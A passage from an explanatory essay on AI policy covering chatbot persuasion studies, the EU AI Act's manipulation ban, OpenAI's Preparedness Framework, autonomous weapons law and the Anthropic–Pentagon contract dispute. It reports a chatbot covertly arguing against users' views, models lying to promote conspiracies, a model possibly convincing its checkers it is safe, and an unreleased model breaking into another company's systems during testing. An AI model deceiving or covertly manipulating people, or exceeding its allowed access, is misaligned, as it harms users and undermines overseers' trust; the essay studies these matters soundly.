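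In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. Giving away part of a bonus is easier than giving away one's own savings, but it is an action and not only a survey answer.

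When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

This study gives more reason than the earlier one to place the danger in the skill itself, since the researchers got these results from general-purpose models that weren't trained specifically to persuade. The skill consists largely of finding relevant facts and writing them quickly, which people also want from a chatbot when they ask about tax law or photosynthesis. Limiting every chatbot to 50 words every 90 seconds would remove the advantage but make the product useless. A messaging platform could more reasonably impose such a limit on political campaigns, but that would restrict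 deployment.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In both studies, people had agreed to talk about a political issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to persuade people only when the subject came up naturally. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used this chatbot, which secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The last group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

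Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary. The open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Velez and his colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political argument. That seems right about ordinary use. It fits the finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims, since a chatbot that waits for users to raise an issue such as the minimum wage may have few chances to make any. The result also suggests that the danger lies mostly in deployment, because the same model can have a large effect or almost none, depending on whether somebody gets people to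 discuss the issue with it.

This result is only partly reassuring. One percentage point is a lot in a close election if a company can influence most voters by that much, and a company that controls a popular chatbot might be able to. A chatbot could also bring up politics itself, which the one in the experiment did not do. However, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that the strong effects in studies had also occurred in the real world and found none. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice.

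The experiment also shows that a more effective influence is not necessarily a more wrongful one. On the hidden-influence account, the covert chatbot was manipulating people, but it hardly changed their views. The open conversation changed many more minds, and if its arguments were honest, neither account gives a reason to object to it. A rule based only on the size of the effect would restrict the open chatbot rather than the covert one.

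Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment on 60 British policy issues, that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. This is compatible with open persuasion being more effective than covert persuasion over eight weeks, because the open conversation was entirely about the policy. People may resist an argument somewhat when they know its purpose and still find a long argument more convincing than a few passing remarks. Merely labelling a message as AI-written does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

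### A chatbot with no influence

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argues that it would backfire if developers tried to remove persuasion from chatbots altogether. *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (Slachmuijlder, 2025) quotes his claim that a machine with no effect on people's beliefs "would lie to try to prevent you from changing your mind".

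Suppose a woman believes that her government spends a quarter of its budget on foreign aid, when the real figure is 1%, and she asks a chatbot for the number. If it tells her, she will probably change her mind about the size of the aid budget, and perhaps about whether to cut it. A chatbot trained to leave her opinions unchanged would have to give a false number, bury the true one in irrelevant detail or cast doubt on it. Explaining something well to people who are wrong about it tends to change their beliefs, so a chatbot that does this cannot avoid influencing people.

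A developer could make the chatbot refuse to discuss politics. Refusing isn't lying, so Stray's argument applies only to a chatbot that answers the question. But the chatbot would still have some political influence, because answers about medicine, history or how mortgages work also change people's political opinions, and it often couldn't know in advance which ones would. To remove all influence, it would have to avoid all such subjects, and then it would be of little use to anyone.

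Stray's own aim is fairness between political sides. He proposes that an answer to a disputed question is neutral if it earns as much approval as possible from both sides, in equal shares. When he compared answers to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, one that set out the arguments on each side scored better on his test than one that gave a verdict or merely called the matter complex. Stray acknowledges that somebody still has to decide which views are legitimate and which are fringe, and that people acting in bad faith could manipulate the ratings. Both sides might also approve of a false answer because it flatters them. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) similarly treats complete political neutrality as impossible and recommends techniques for approximating it.

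So there is a good case against removing persuasion as such. Miller's test for embodied values leads to a similar conclusion about general-purpose chatbots, because the features that make them persuasive also make them informative, which is another reasonable justification for those features.

### Training for a change of mind

A narrower rule would leave that general ability alone but stop developers from training a model to change people's minds regardless of whether their new opinions were better supported. Developers could still reward a model for clear and accurate explanations, which would sometimes change people's opinions.

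The reply-picking model in the 2025 experiments is a good example of what such a rule would forbid. Hackenburg and colleagues built it to study how persuasive AI could become, but a political consultant could build one to win an election. The truth of a claim affects the model's choices only as far as it helps predict agreement. Its function is therefore much closer to an undressing app's than a general chatbot's is, even though a public health agency might want to use one to persuade people to stop smoking.

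A ban on training chatbots to persuade would also have to cover any second model that chooses among a chatbot's drafts, because selecting replies this way leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

This rule gives inspectors something to look for, because a developer who trains for persuasion needs data on what people believed before and after a conversation, or some substitute for it. Such records would be better evidence of purpose than the chatbot's replies, which may look just like an ordinary explanation.

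The rule would miss a good deal, though. Instructions alone made models up to 27% more persuasive, without any training. Ordinary post-training may also have made GPT-4o more persuasive by accident. Companies can also train models on substitutes for belief change. A company that trains a shopping assistant on completed sales is training it to persuade, whatever the company calls it, and one that trains on customer satisfaction may be doing so indirectly. Legislators would have to decide whether to include sales, and if they did, the rule would affect much more than politics.

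Developers can also limit what a persuasive model may say. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. When the model had permission to lie, it could raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling it to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

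This approach has the advantage of targeting deception, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong. It would not help the café owner, whose chatbot told her the truth. She would need a rule requiring the company to disclose that it was trying to influence her. A ban on training for persuasion, a demand for accuracy and a duty to disclose therefore address different problems, and a regulator worried about all three problems would need all three rules.

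### The harm condition in the AI Act

European legislators chose to regulate certain techniques, and only where they lead to harm. The manipulation ban in Article 5 of the AI Act covers both selling and using a system, like several of the other bans there. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
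3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it has a similar harm condition.

Suppose a betting company's chatbot learns that a customer is in debt and invents a story about other customers who won their money back. He bets his remaining savings and loses them. This probably meets every condition of the ban. It is no defence that the company never meant to ruin him, because the effect is enough.

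The ban is much harder to apply to the café owner's case. Hiding the company's aim may count as a manipulative technique. But she received accurate studies, so it is doubtful that the chatbot appreciably impaired her ability to decide, and a new opinion about the minimum wage is not obviously a significant harm. The Act's recitals emphasise damage to people's health and finances. A company could probably also release a chatbot like the one in the eight-week experiment in Europe without breaching the ban, because that chatbot barely changed anyone's view.

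The harm condition keeps the ban from covering nearly all advertising, which the recitals say is not in itself manipulative if it is lawful. Without the condition, regulators would have to decide in many harmless cases whether an advertisement had impaired somebody's judgement. The ban on undressing apps needs no such condition because a realistic fake nude made without the person's consent wrongs them as soon as it exists.

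The drawback is that political influence tends to be small for each person and spread over many people. A covert campaign that moved every voter by one point might decide an election without harming any individual voter in a way a court would recognise. Someone could argue that voters as a group had suffered significant harm, but it would be very hard to prove that the chatbot caused it. Other laws, such as those on political advertising, may suit this problem better.

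The Act does not limit how persuasive a chatbot can be. A company may build one and sell it in Europe as long as the chatbot does not use the forbidden techniques with these consequences.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a dangerous capability. Its Preparedness Framework is the procedure it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, and graded each from low to critical.

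OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the capabilities OpenAI tracks. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that people could not already cause the same harm with older tools, and the harm has to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for tracing where content came from.

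Persuasion meets some of the criteria fairly well. Researchers can measure it, and a chatbot that can talk tirelessly and expertly to millions of people at once is arguably new. Persuasion meets the severity criterion less well, because changing someone's opinion doesn't directly injure anyone. Its effects are also gradual, and most of them faded within months in the experiments. But an election can have irreversible consequences, even if the voters later change their minds back.

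According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead relies on its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and on limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. These are mostly restrictions on use. The change follows a general principle in the new framework, that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

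Critics of the removal included the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who said in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the original framework, because other companies' frameworks left it out. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not even kept it as a "Research Category", a lower tier for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. Shyam Krishna, who studies AI policy at RAND Europe, was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own rules on development and use, and that it was unclear how this would work out in politics.

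Mowshowitz's point about the lower tier seems right. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to that tier in the same revision, so it had a place for risks that it did not want to track fully but still wanted to study. Persuasion could also contribute to other dangers. A model might talk an employee into handing over a password or convince the people checking it that it is safe. The framework mentions this kind of deception under a Research Category on long sequences of autonomous actions, but it no longer has a category for persuasive skill in general. OpenAI says it still studies its models' persuasive abilities, but no level of that ability would now trigger the framework's safeguards before a release.

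Rules on use also fail to cover OpenAI itself. They bind customers who want to run a campaign, but the company decides which positions its own models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if everyone has access to the same persuasive AI, power may shift to the companies that supply it. A company cannot reassure people about that risk just by promising to investigate its customers. It would help if outsiders could test how far each new model moves opinions, and in which direction.

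In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and an unreleased model had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing. Neither reason involved persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as critical for hacking. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, so persuasion apparently still falls under its usage rules.

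## Weapons that choose their own targets

OpenAI could decide by itself to stop tracking persuasion, but autonomous weapons are mostly a matter for governments, which have discussed them at the United Nations for more than ten years. According to *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, governments have made limited progress because they remain divided. For decades, warships have carried weapons that choose their own targets, with few complaints, even though many people think nobody should build a machine that decides whom to kill.

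### Selecting and attacking a target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack one or more targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition in a 2023 directive, which *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) compares with others. The weapon usually selects targets by comparing what its sensors detect with a **target profile**, a description of what it should attack, such as the shape and heat of a tank. A person may choose the profile, the area and the time without knowing exactly what the weapon will hit.

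A drone that flies itself to a house its operator picked is not autonomous in this sense, because the operator selected the target. The definition doesn't require AI. A landmine comes close to meeting it, since the soldier who lays the mine doesn't choose who will step on it. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the American law professor O'Connell instead treats AI as the distinctive feature. She has in mind a much smaller but more frightening group of weapons, which roam in search of targets and whose learning may override the limits in their original programming.

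The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, classifies it as a threat and fires, because the crew may have only seconds to react. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx mistakenly shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. But the gun is meant to shoot at objects rather than people, it covers a small area around the ship, and sailors can switch it off.

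Suppose an army releases a hundred small drones over a town to kill anyone carrying a rifle. The drones may meet a farmer guarding his sheep, a police officer, or a soldier holding up his rifle to surrender. They may search for hours, far from anyone who could stop them. The definition covers both these drones and the Phalanx, so it cannot be the test of which weapons are wrong.

### Use in recent wars

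Armies seem to have used autonomy mostly for the last stage of an attack. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with drones. Its security service said that operators controlled the drones remotely, and that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal. People had chosen the targets in advance. In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. With this software, a soldier designates a target and authorises the attack, and the drones then coordinate the timing among themselves.

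The Russian V2U drone may go further. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that it could search for and select targets using its onboard computer. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound lawless. Examining a captured drone can reveal what it was able to do, but not whether a person chose its last target, so most claims about autonomous attacks are hard to check.

Accounts from 2026 are more general. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls them "already a reality" but doesn't describe a particular attack. The ICRC also sees a trend towards looser limits on where armies use these weapons and what they use them against.

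### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this could be tried for a war crime.

Sparrow looked for somebody to hold responsible in the pilot's place and found nobody suitable. The programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the more it learns from experience, the less they determine what it does. The officer who launched it did not order this attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

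Suppose instead that the machine never makes mistakes, although the people who give it orders still might. It bombs surrendering soldiers only if somebody tells it to, and that person is then the war criminal. There is no responsibility gap, because the gap depended on the machine doing something that nobody had chosen. Sparrow's objection therefore depends largely on the machine making mistakes, although it may remain valid for a long time.

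Even if somebody must answer for lawful killings too, an officer who sends a perfect machine against an enemy battalion can answer for the attack, much as an artillery officer can answer for shelling people he never sees.

For machines that do err, a government could narrow the gap by making commanders liable if they release a weapon they know is faulty. Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish people for what they cannot control, but a commander usually controls whether to launch. A commander is harder to blame if his superiors assured him that the weapon was reliable. The people who tested and approved it would then deserve more of the blame, but there may be so many of them that no court could convict any one.

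### Dignity and the decision to kill

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the American philosopher Peter Asaro argued that killing somebody is justified only if a person has considered the reasons for doing it in that situation. He compared this with a criminal trial, which requires human judgement as well as the correct application of rules. In his view, a machine's killings are arbitrary even if it picks the right people, because it can match a man to a profile but cannot understand what it means to end his life.

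Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, made a similar argument to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, as its expert on unlawful killings. He thought that perhaps even machines able to comply with the law of war should not have the power of life and death over people. He asked governments to suspend testing and production, as well as use, until they had agreed on rules. An ICRC expert raised the same concern in 2026, saying that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

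This objection is one of principle, because it would apply even to a machine that never errs. Such a machine would kill only people whom soldiers may lawfully kill, but nobody would have considered whether a particular man had to die at that moment.

The main weakness of Asaro's argument is that ordinary warfare often fails the standard it sets. A gunner who shells a trench at night knows nothing about the individuals in it. Asaro could answer that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, at least judged that shelling that trench at that time was justified. If a drone searches for six hours before it attacks, nobody has made such a judgement about the attack. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, because it grows with the time and distance between launch and attack.

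It is also unclear how much weight the dignity objection should have. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would kill ten civilians by mistake, whereas perfect machines would kill none. Those ten people have dignity too, and their families would take little comfort in knowing a human made the mistake. Someone who thinks machines must never decide to kill has to accept the ten deaths. It seems more plausible that dignity is a strong reason against such weapons, but one that saving enough lives could outweigh.

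### Whether such weapons are evil in themselves

In *Terminating the Terminator* (2013), the American ethicist Wendell Wallach urged the US president to declare that attacks by fully autonomous weapons violate the law of war. He called such attacks *mala in se*, a Latin term for things that are evil in themselves and not merely because a law forbids them.

Wallach's reasons don't quite support this label. He argued that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, weigh military gains against civilian deaths, feel empathy or take responsibility. A machine that never erred would get the first two right, and its inability to take responsibility would mostly stop mattering, so only the lack of empathy would clearly remain as an objection.

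Empathy sometimes matters in war, because soldiers may spare an enemy they could lawfully shoot. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not fire at a man who was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. A machine that followed the law perfectly might well have shot him. This is a good reason to regret replacing soldiers with machines. But most soldiers in battle do shoot, and it is hard to see why the same lawful attack should become evil because the attacker felt nothing.

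Wallach also condemned the machine's attack rather than the machine itself, so someone who thinks artifacts are neutral could agree with him and still call the drone neutral. Unlike the gas chambers, which were built to murder prisoners, the drone does not have a plainly wrongful function, because killing enemy soldiers can be lawful in war. The case for banning it therefore has to rest on how it selects people, or on what is likely to happen once armies have it.

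### Arkin's case for the machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A soldier who can't tell whether a figure in a doorway is armed may shoot to save his own life. A robot can wait to find out, because the army can replace it, and it has no urge to avenge a dead friend.

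Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all civilians deserved respect. He also designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack a robot proposes against the law and the robot's orders, and blocks any that would violate either. The governor resembles the artificial conscience in the text games, except that it forbids harmful actions instead of making them less attractive.

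Governments accepted at least part of this in the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 80/57*, which recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians better in certain circumstances. The ICRC replies that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts of recent years have brought widespread devastation, not better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust weapons makers' promises, but it is weaker evidence against Arkin, because people still chose many of the targets in those conflicts and he was describing machines that did not exist yet. He favoured a moratorium until machines could match soldiers.

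A better reply is that an army could get much of the benefit without the autonomy. If a program can recognise an unlawful attack, the army can use it to check attacks that soldiers propose. The soldiers would still choose the targets, and the program could only block attacks. This would not help in the few seconds before a missile hits a ship, but soldiers usually have more time to decide whether to kill a person.

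Another problem is that Arkin compares one soldier with one machine, but the number of civilian deaths also depends on how often armies attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers kill 20 civilians by mistake in 1,000 attacks and that machines halve the rate. If the machines are so cheap and safe for the army using them that it carries out 3,000 attacks, they will kill 30. This objection would not apply to a machine that never erred, but the worry about orders would remain. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd of protesters, whereas a government that controls the ethical governor can change its rules so that the machine will fire.

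### Reliability, escalation and proliferation

The remaining objections depend on circumstances. The most familiar is that these weapons may be unreliable, which is also why Anthropic has refused to let its model Claude run fully autonomous weapons. The ICRC is especially worried about AI that may respond differently each time it meets the same situation, because its users cannot predict whom or what it will strike.

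To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong person less than once in 10,000 attacks, an army would need about 30,000 realistic trials with no such errors. The enemy can also make those trials less relevant by changing uniforms or tactics. Still, an army could in principle do enough testing to prove the weapon reliable, and unreliability would then no longer be an objection to it.

Governments also warn in the UN General Assembly resolution that autonomous weapons may lower the threshold for conflict, escalate it and spread to armed groups. Better engineering would not resolve these worries. Suppose two hostile countries patrol a border with armed drones, each programmed to return fire. A single shot could start a battle before any officer understood what was happening, even if every drone worked correctly.

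Proliferation may get worse as the technology improves, since more people will want a weapon that works. These objections are still contingent in the same sense as those based on expected misuse, because a pause before drones return fire or strict control over sales would weaken them. They also apply to some weapons much more than others. A criminal gang has little use for a ship's missile defence, but it could use a small drone that finds and kills one particular person.

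### Two tiers of rules

Because the objections apply unevenly, most proposed treaties would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC supports this approach. It would ban unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. For others, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of the attack. The drones over the town would be illegal, but a Phalanx could remain in use under limits it mostly meets already.

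In August 2026 the ICRC proposed specific wording to the Group of Governmental Experts, where states negotiate about these weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the group's July draft as a basis for a treaty and asked for two more rules. The table shows those two rules and two from the draft that the ICRC wanted to keep.

| Rule | Source | Where it draws the line |
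|---|---|---|
| No developing or using weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people | ICRC addition | By design or by use |
| Armies may use autonomous weapons only against military objectives "by nature" | ICRC addition | By use |
| No using weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | July draft | By use, although the design may make this impossible |
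| The functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets must be adequately predictable and reliable | July draft | By design |

The wording about presence, proximity or contact comes from the 1997 mine ban, which covers only mines "designed" to explode like this. The ICRC's version covers weapons "designed or used" in this way. The words "or used" matter because a target profile is software. A manufacturer may sell a drone that recognises only tanks, and the army that buys it may load a profile that recognises people. The army would then break the ICRC's rule, even though the drone was not designed to target people.

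The ICRC's wording is narrower than the mine ban in another way, because it covers only developing and using the weapons, not stockpiling or selling them. Negotiators might add those acts later, but under the current wording, a country that bought such drones and stored them could argue that it had neither developed nor used them.

The rule about military objectives limits which objects a weapon may attack. Missiles, tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front becomes one through its use. If the bus goes back to carrying schoolchildren before the drone finds it, the drone will attack it with the children on board, because it still matches the target profile. This danger is much smaller with tanks, because their status doesn't depend on how they are being used.

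These rules do not prevent machines from killing people. A tank usually has a crew, and a drone that selects the tank kills them without anyone having considered whether they should die. Anyone who objects to autonomous weapons because of human dignity should find this nearly as troubling as a drone that selects a soldier on foot. The ICRC can allow it because the reasons in its working paper are mostly about risk:

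- It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- Police might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort.
- Armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

A machine that could reliably recognise surrender would remove much of the first risk, but the other two would remain. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president have argued more from principle. *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* quotes their joint appeal from 2023, which calls the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross". The arguments about risk may be more useful in negotiations, because a government can accept them without agreeing that a machine's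 decision to kill is wrong in itself. But a ban based on those arguments is open to challenge if the machines improve.

### A definition based on capability

The expert group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which governments added the protocol on blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, the first time its members had agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

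In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and criticises the definition. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of" finding, choosing and lethally attacking a target without further action by the operator. Governments disputed nearly every part of the definition.

Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on what a system was designed to do. Ireland objected that this would create a loophole, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group rejected the proposals. Before it adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that what matters is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function, according to another United Nations transcript.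 So if a weapon can work without a human approving its targets, its manufacturer can't escape the definition by saying it intended a human to approve every one.

This test is broader than the ones for mines and blinding lasers, which depend on design. It suits a definition meant to cover both acceptable and unacceptable weapons. It would be much too broad for a complete ban, because it would probably include many missile defences.

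A December 2025 draft in the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) counted components as part of a weapon only if they were "functionally integrated" with it. The final text requires only that they operate together. The chair considered this a simpler wording of the same requirement, but Sari doubts it. A missile battery may use data from a military weather station without needing that data to fire. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one, and so might any networked sensor that could help find a target. Governments might then have to carry out legal reviews of equipment that isn't a weapon.

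**Lethality.** South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force or causing death. Panama replied that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which also protects people from injury and civilian buildings from damage. The compromise mentions loss of life, but the chair stated that the words "is capable of" apply to loss of life too. A weapon that can kill therefore appears to meet the definition even if a particular attack only destroys an empty truck.

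The definition excludes a system if military personnel have themselves determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that personnel have identified. Without this exclusion, the definition might cover ordinary missiles that guide themselves after launch. The exclusion does not apply if personnel choose only a category, such as tanks, and leave the weapon to decide which objects belong to it. It would probably apply to the drones in Ukraine's attack on the bombers, at least if the operators had assigned each drone an aircraft or a row of aircraft.

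Brazil, Pakistan and Ireland saw a loophole here as well. A commander may correctly identify a column of trucks as military, but if the weapon circles for six hours before attacking, aid workers may have joined the column by then. Ireland pointed out that the commander's judgement gets less reliable as time passes and the weapon moves. Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", because it would require a person to have determined each target, not just the group. The chair's explanation partly addresses this, but the wording did not change.

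The report, which is not binding, also contains agreed paragraphs on human judgement and control, reducing risks, and accountability. During the final week, the chair removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. According to a third United Nations transcript, he explained that some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. Without that paragraph, the report probably covers building such weapons less fully than using them.

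### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties then had to decide at the CCW's Review Conference in November what to do with the report. Their positions were fairly clear from a preparatory meeting the week after the report's adoption. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes an automatic transcript of that meeting.

**Russia** opposed new rules. It argued that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that there are no convincing reasons for additional bans, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Like Arkin, it expected the weapons to reduce the harm of war.

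**The United States** praised the definition and the paragraphs on human control. It wanted several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, along with voluntary exchanges about each country's practices, but did not call for a treaty.

**China** supported developing rules within the CCW and wanted a new mandate that everyone could accept, but said little about the content. In 2022 it had called weapons unacceptable only if they were impossible to switch off and could expand their own abilities by learning, a combination few armies would want.

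**The states seeking a treaty** were the largest group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them and wanted negotiations to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). Austria warned that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle the open questions. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules in August. Halfway through the Review Conference, it counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

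Other states took positions closer to those of Russia and the United States. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report would not become a step towards a treaty.

In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol to be ready by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). A clear majority supported this early in the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what happened to the proposal over the final days. Løvold plainly wants a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him.

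By Friday afternoon, the proposed "protocol" had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters of a treaty kept making concessions in the hope of satisfying Russia and the United States. The protocol became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and by half past three the text contained neither.

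The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. It also no longer mentions prohibitions, so the parties are free to adopt a two-tier approach but not committed to one. Because the mandate requires consensus, any of the 128 parties, including Russia and the United States, can veto a binding rule.

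Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to negotiate it outside the CCW. Governments produced the mine ban this way, after talks within the CCW had brought only weaker rules. Such a treaty could be stricter because its opponents would not take part in the negotiations, but it would not bind them. South Africa, which supports negotiations, had warned in September that moving them outside the CCW would deepen the divisions between states.

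On 3 December, the ICRC renewed its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). The ban would not affect ships' missile defences or require Russia or the United States to give up autonomous weapons that attack tanks. But it would prevent both countries from developing the drones that might be most useful against infantry, which may be why they are unwilling to negotiate about it.

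## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over uses of Claude

Governments have not agreed on binding limits for autonomous weapons, but a company that supplies an army can write its own limits into the contract, as Anthropic did with its model Claude. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of those limits, which led to a public break with the US Department of Defense, called the Department of War by the Trump administration. The dispute is an unusually clear test of a use restriction because both sides wanted the military to have the model and neither proposed removing any of its abilities. They disagreed only about two uses and who should decide on them.

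### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

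In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

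Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats Claude as essential to it.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides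 were "very close" to a deal.

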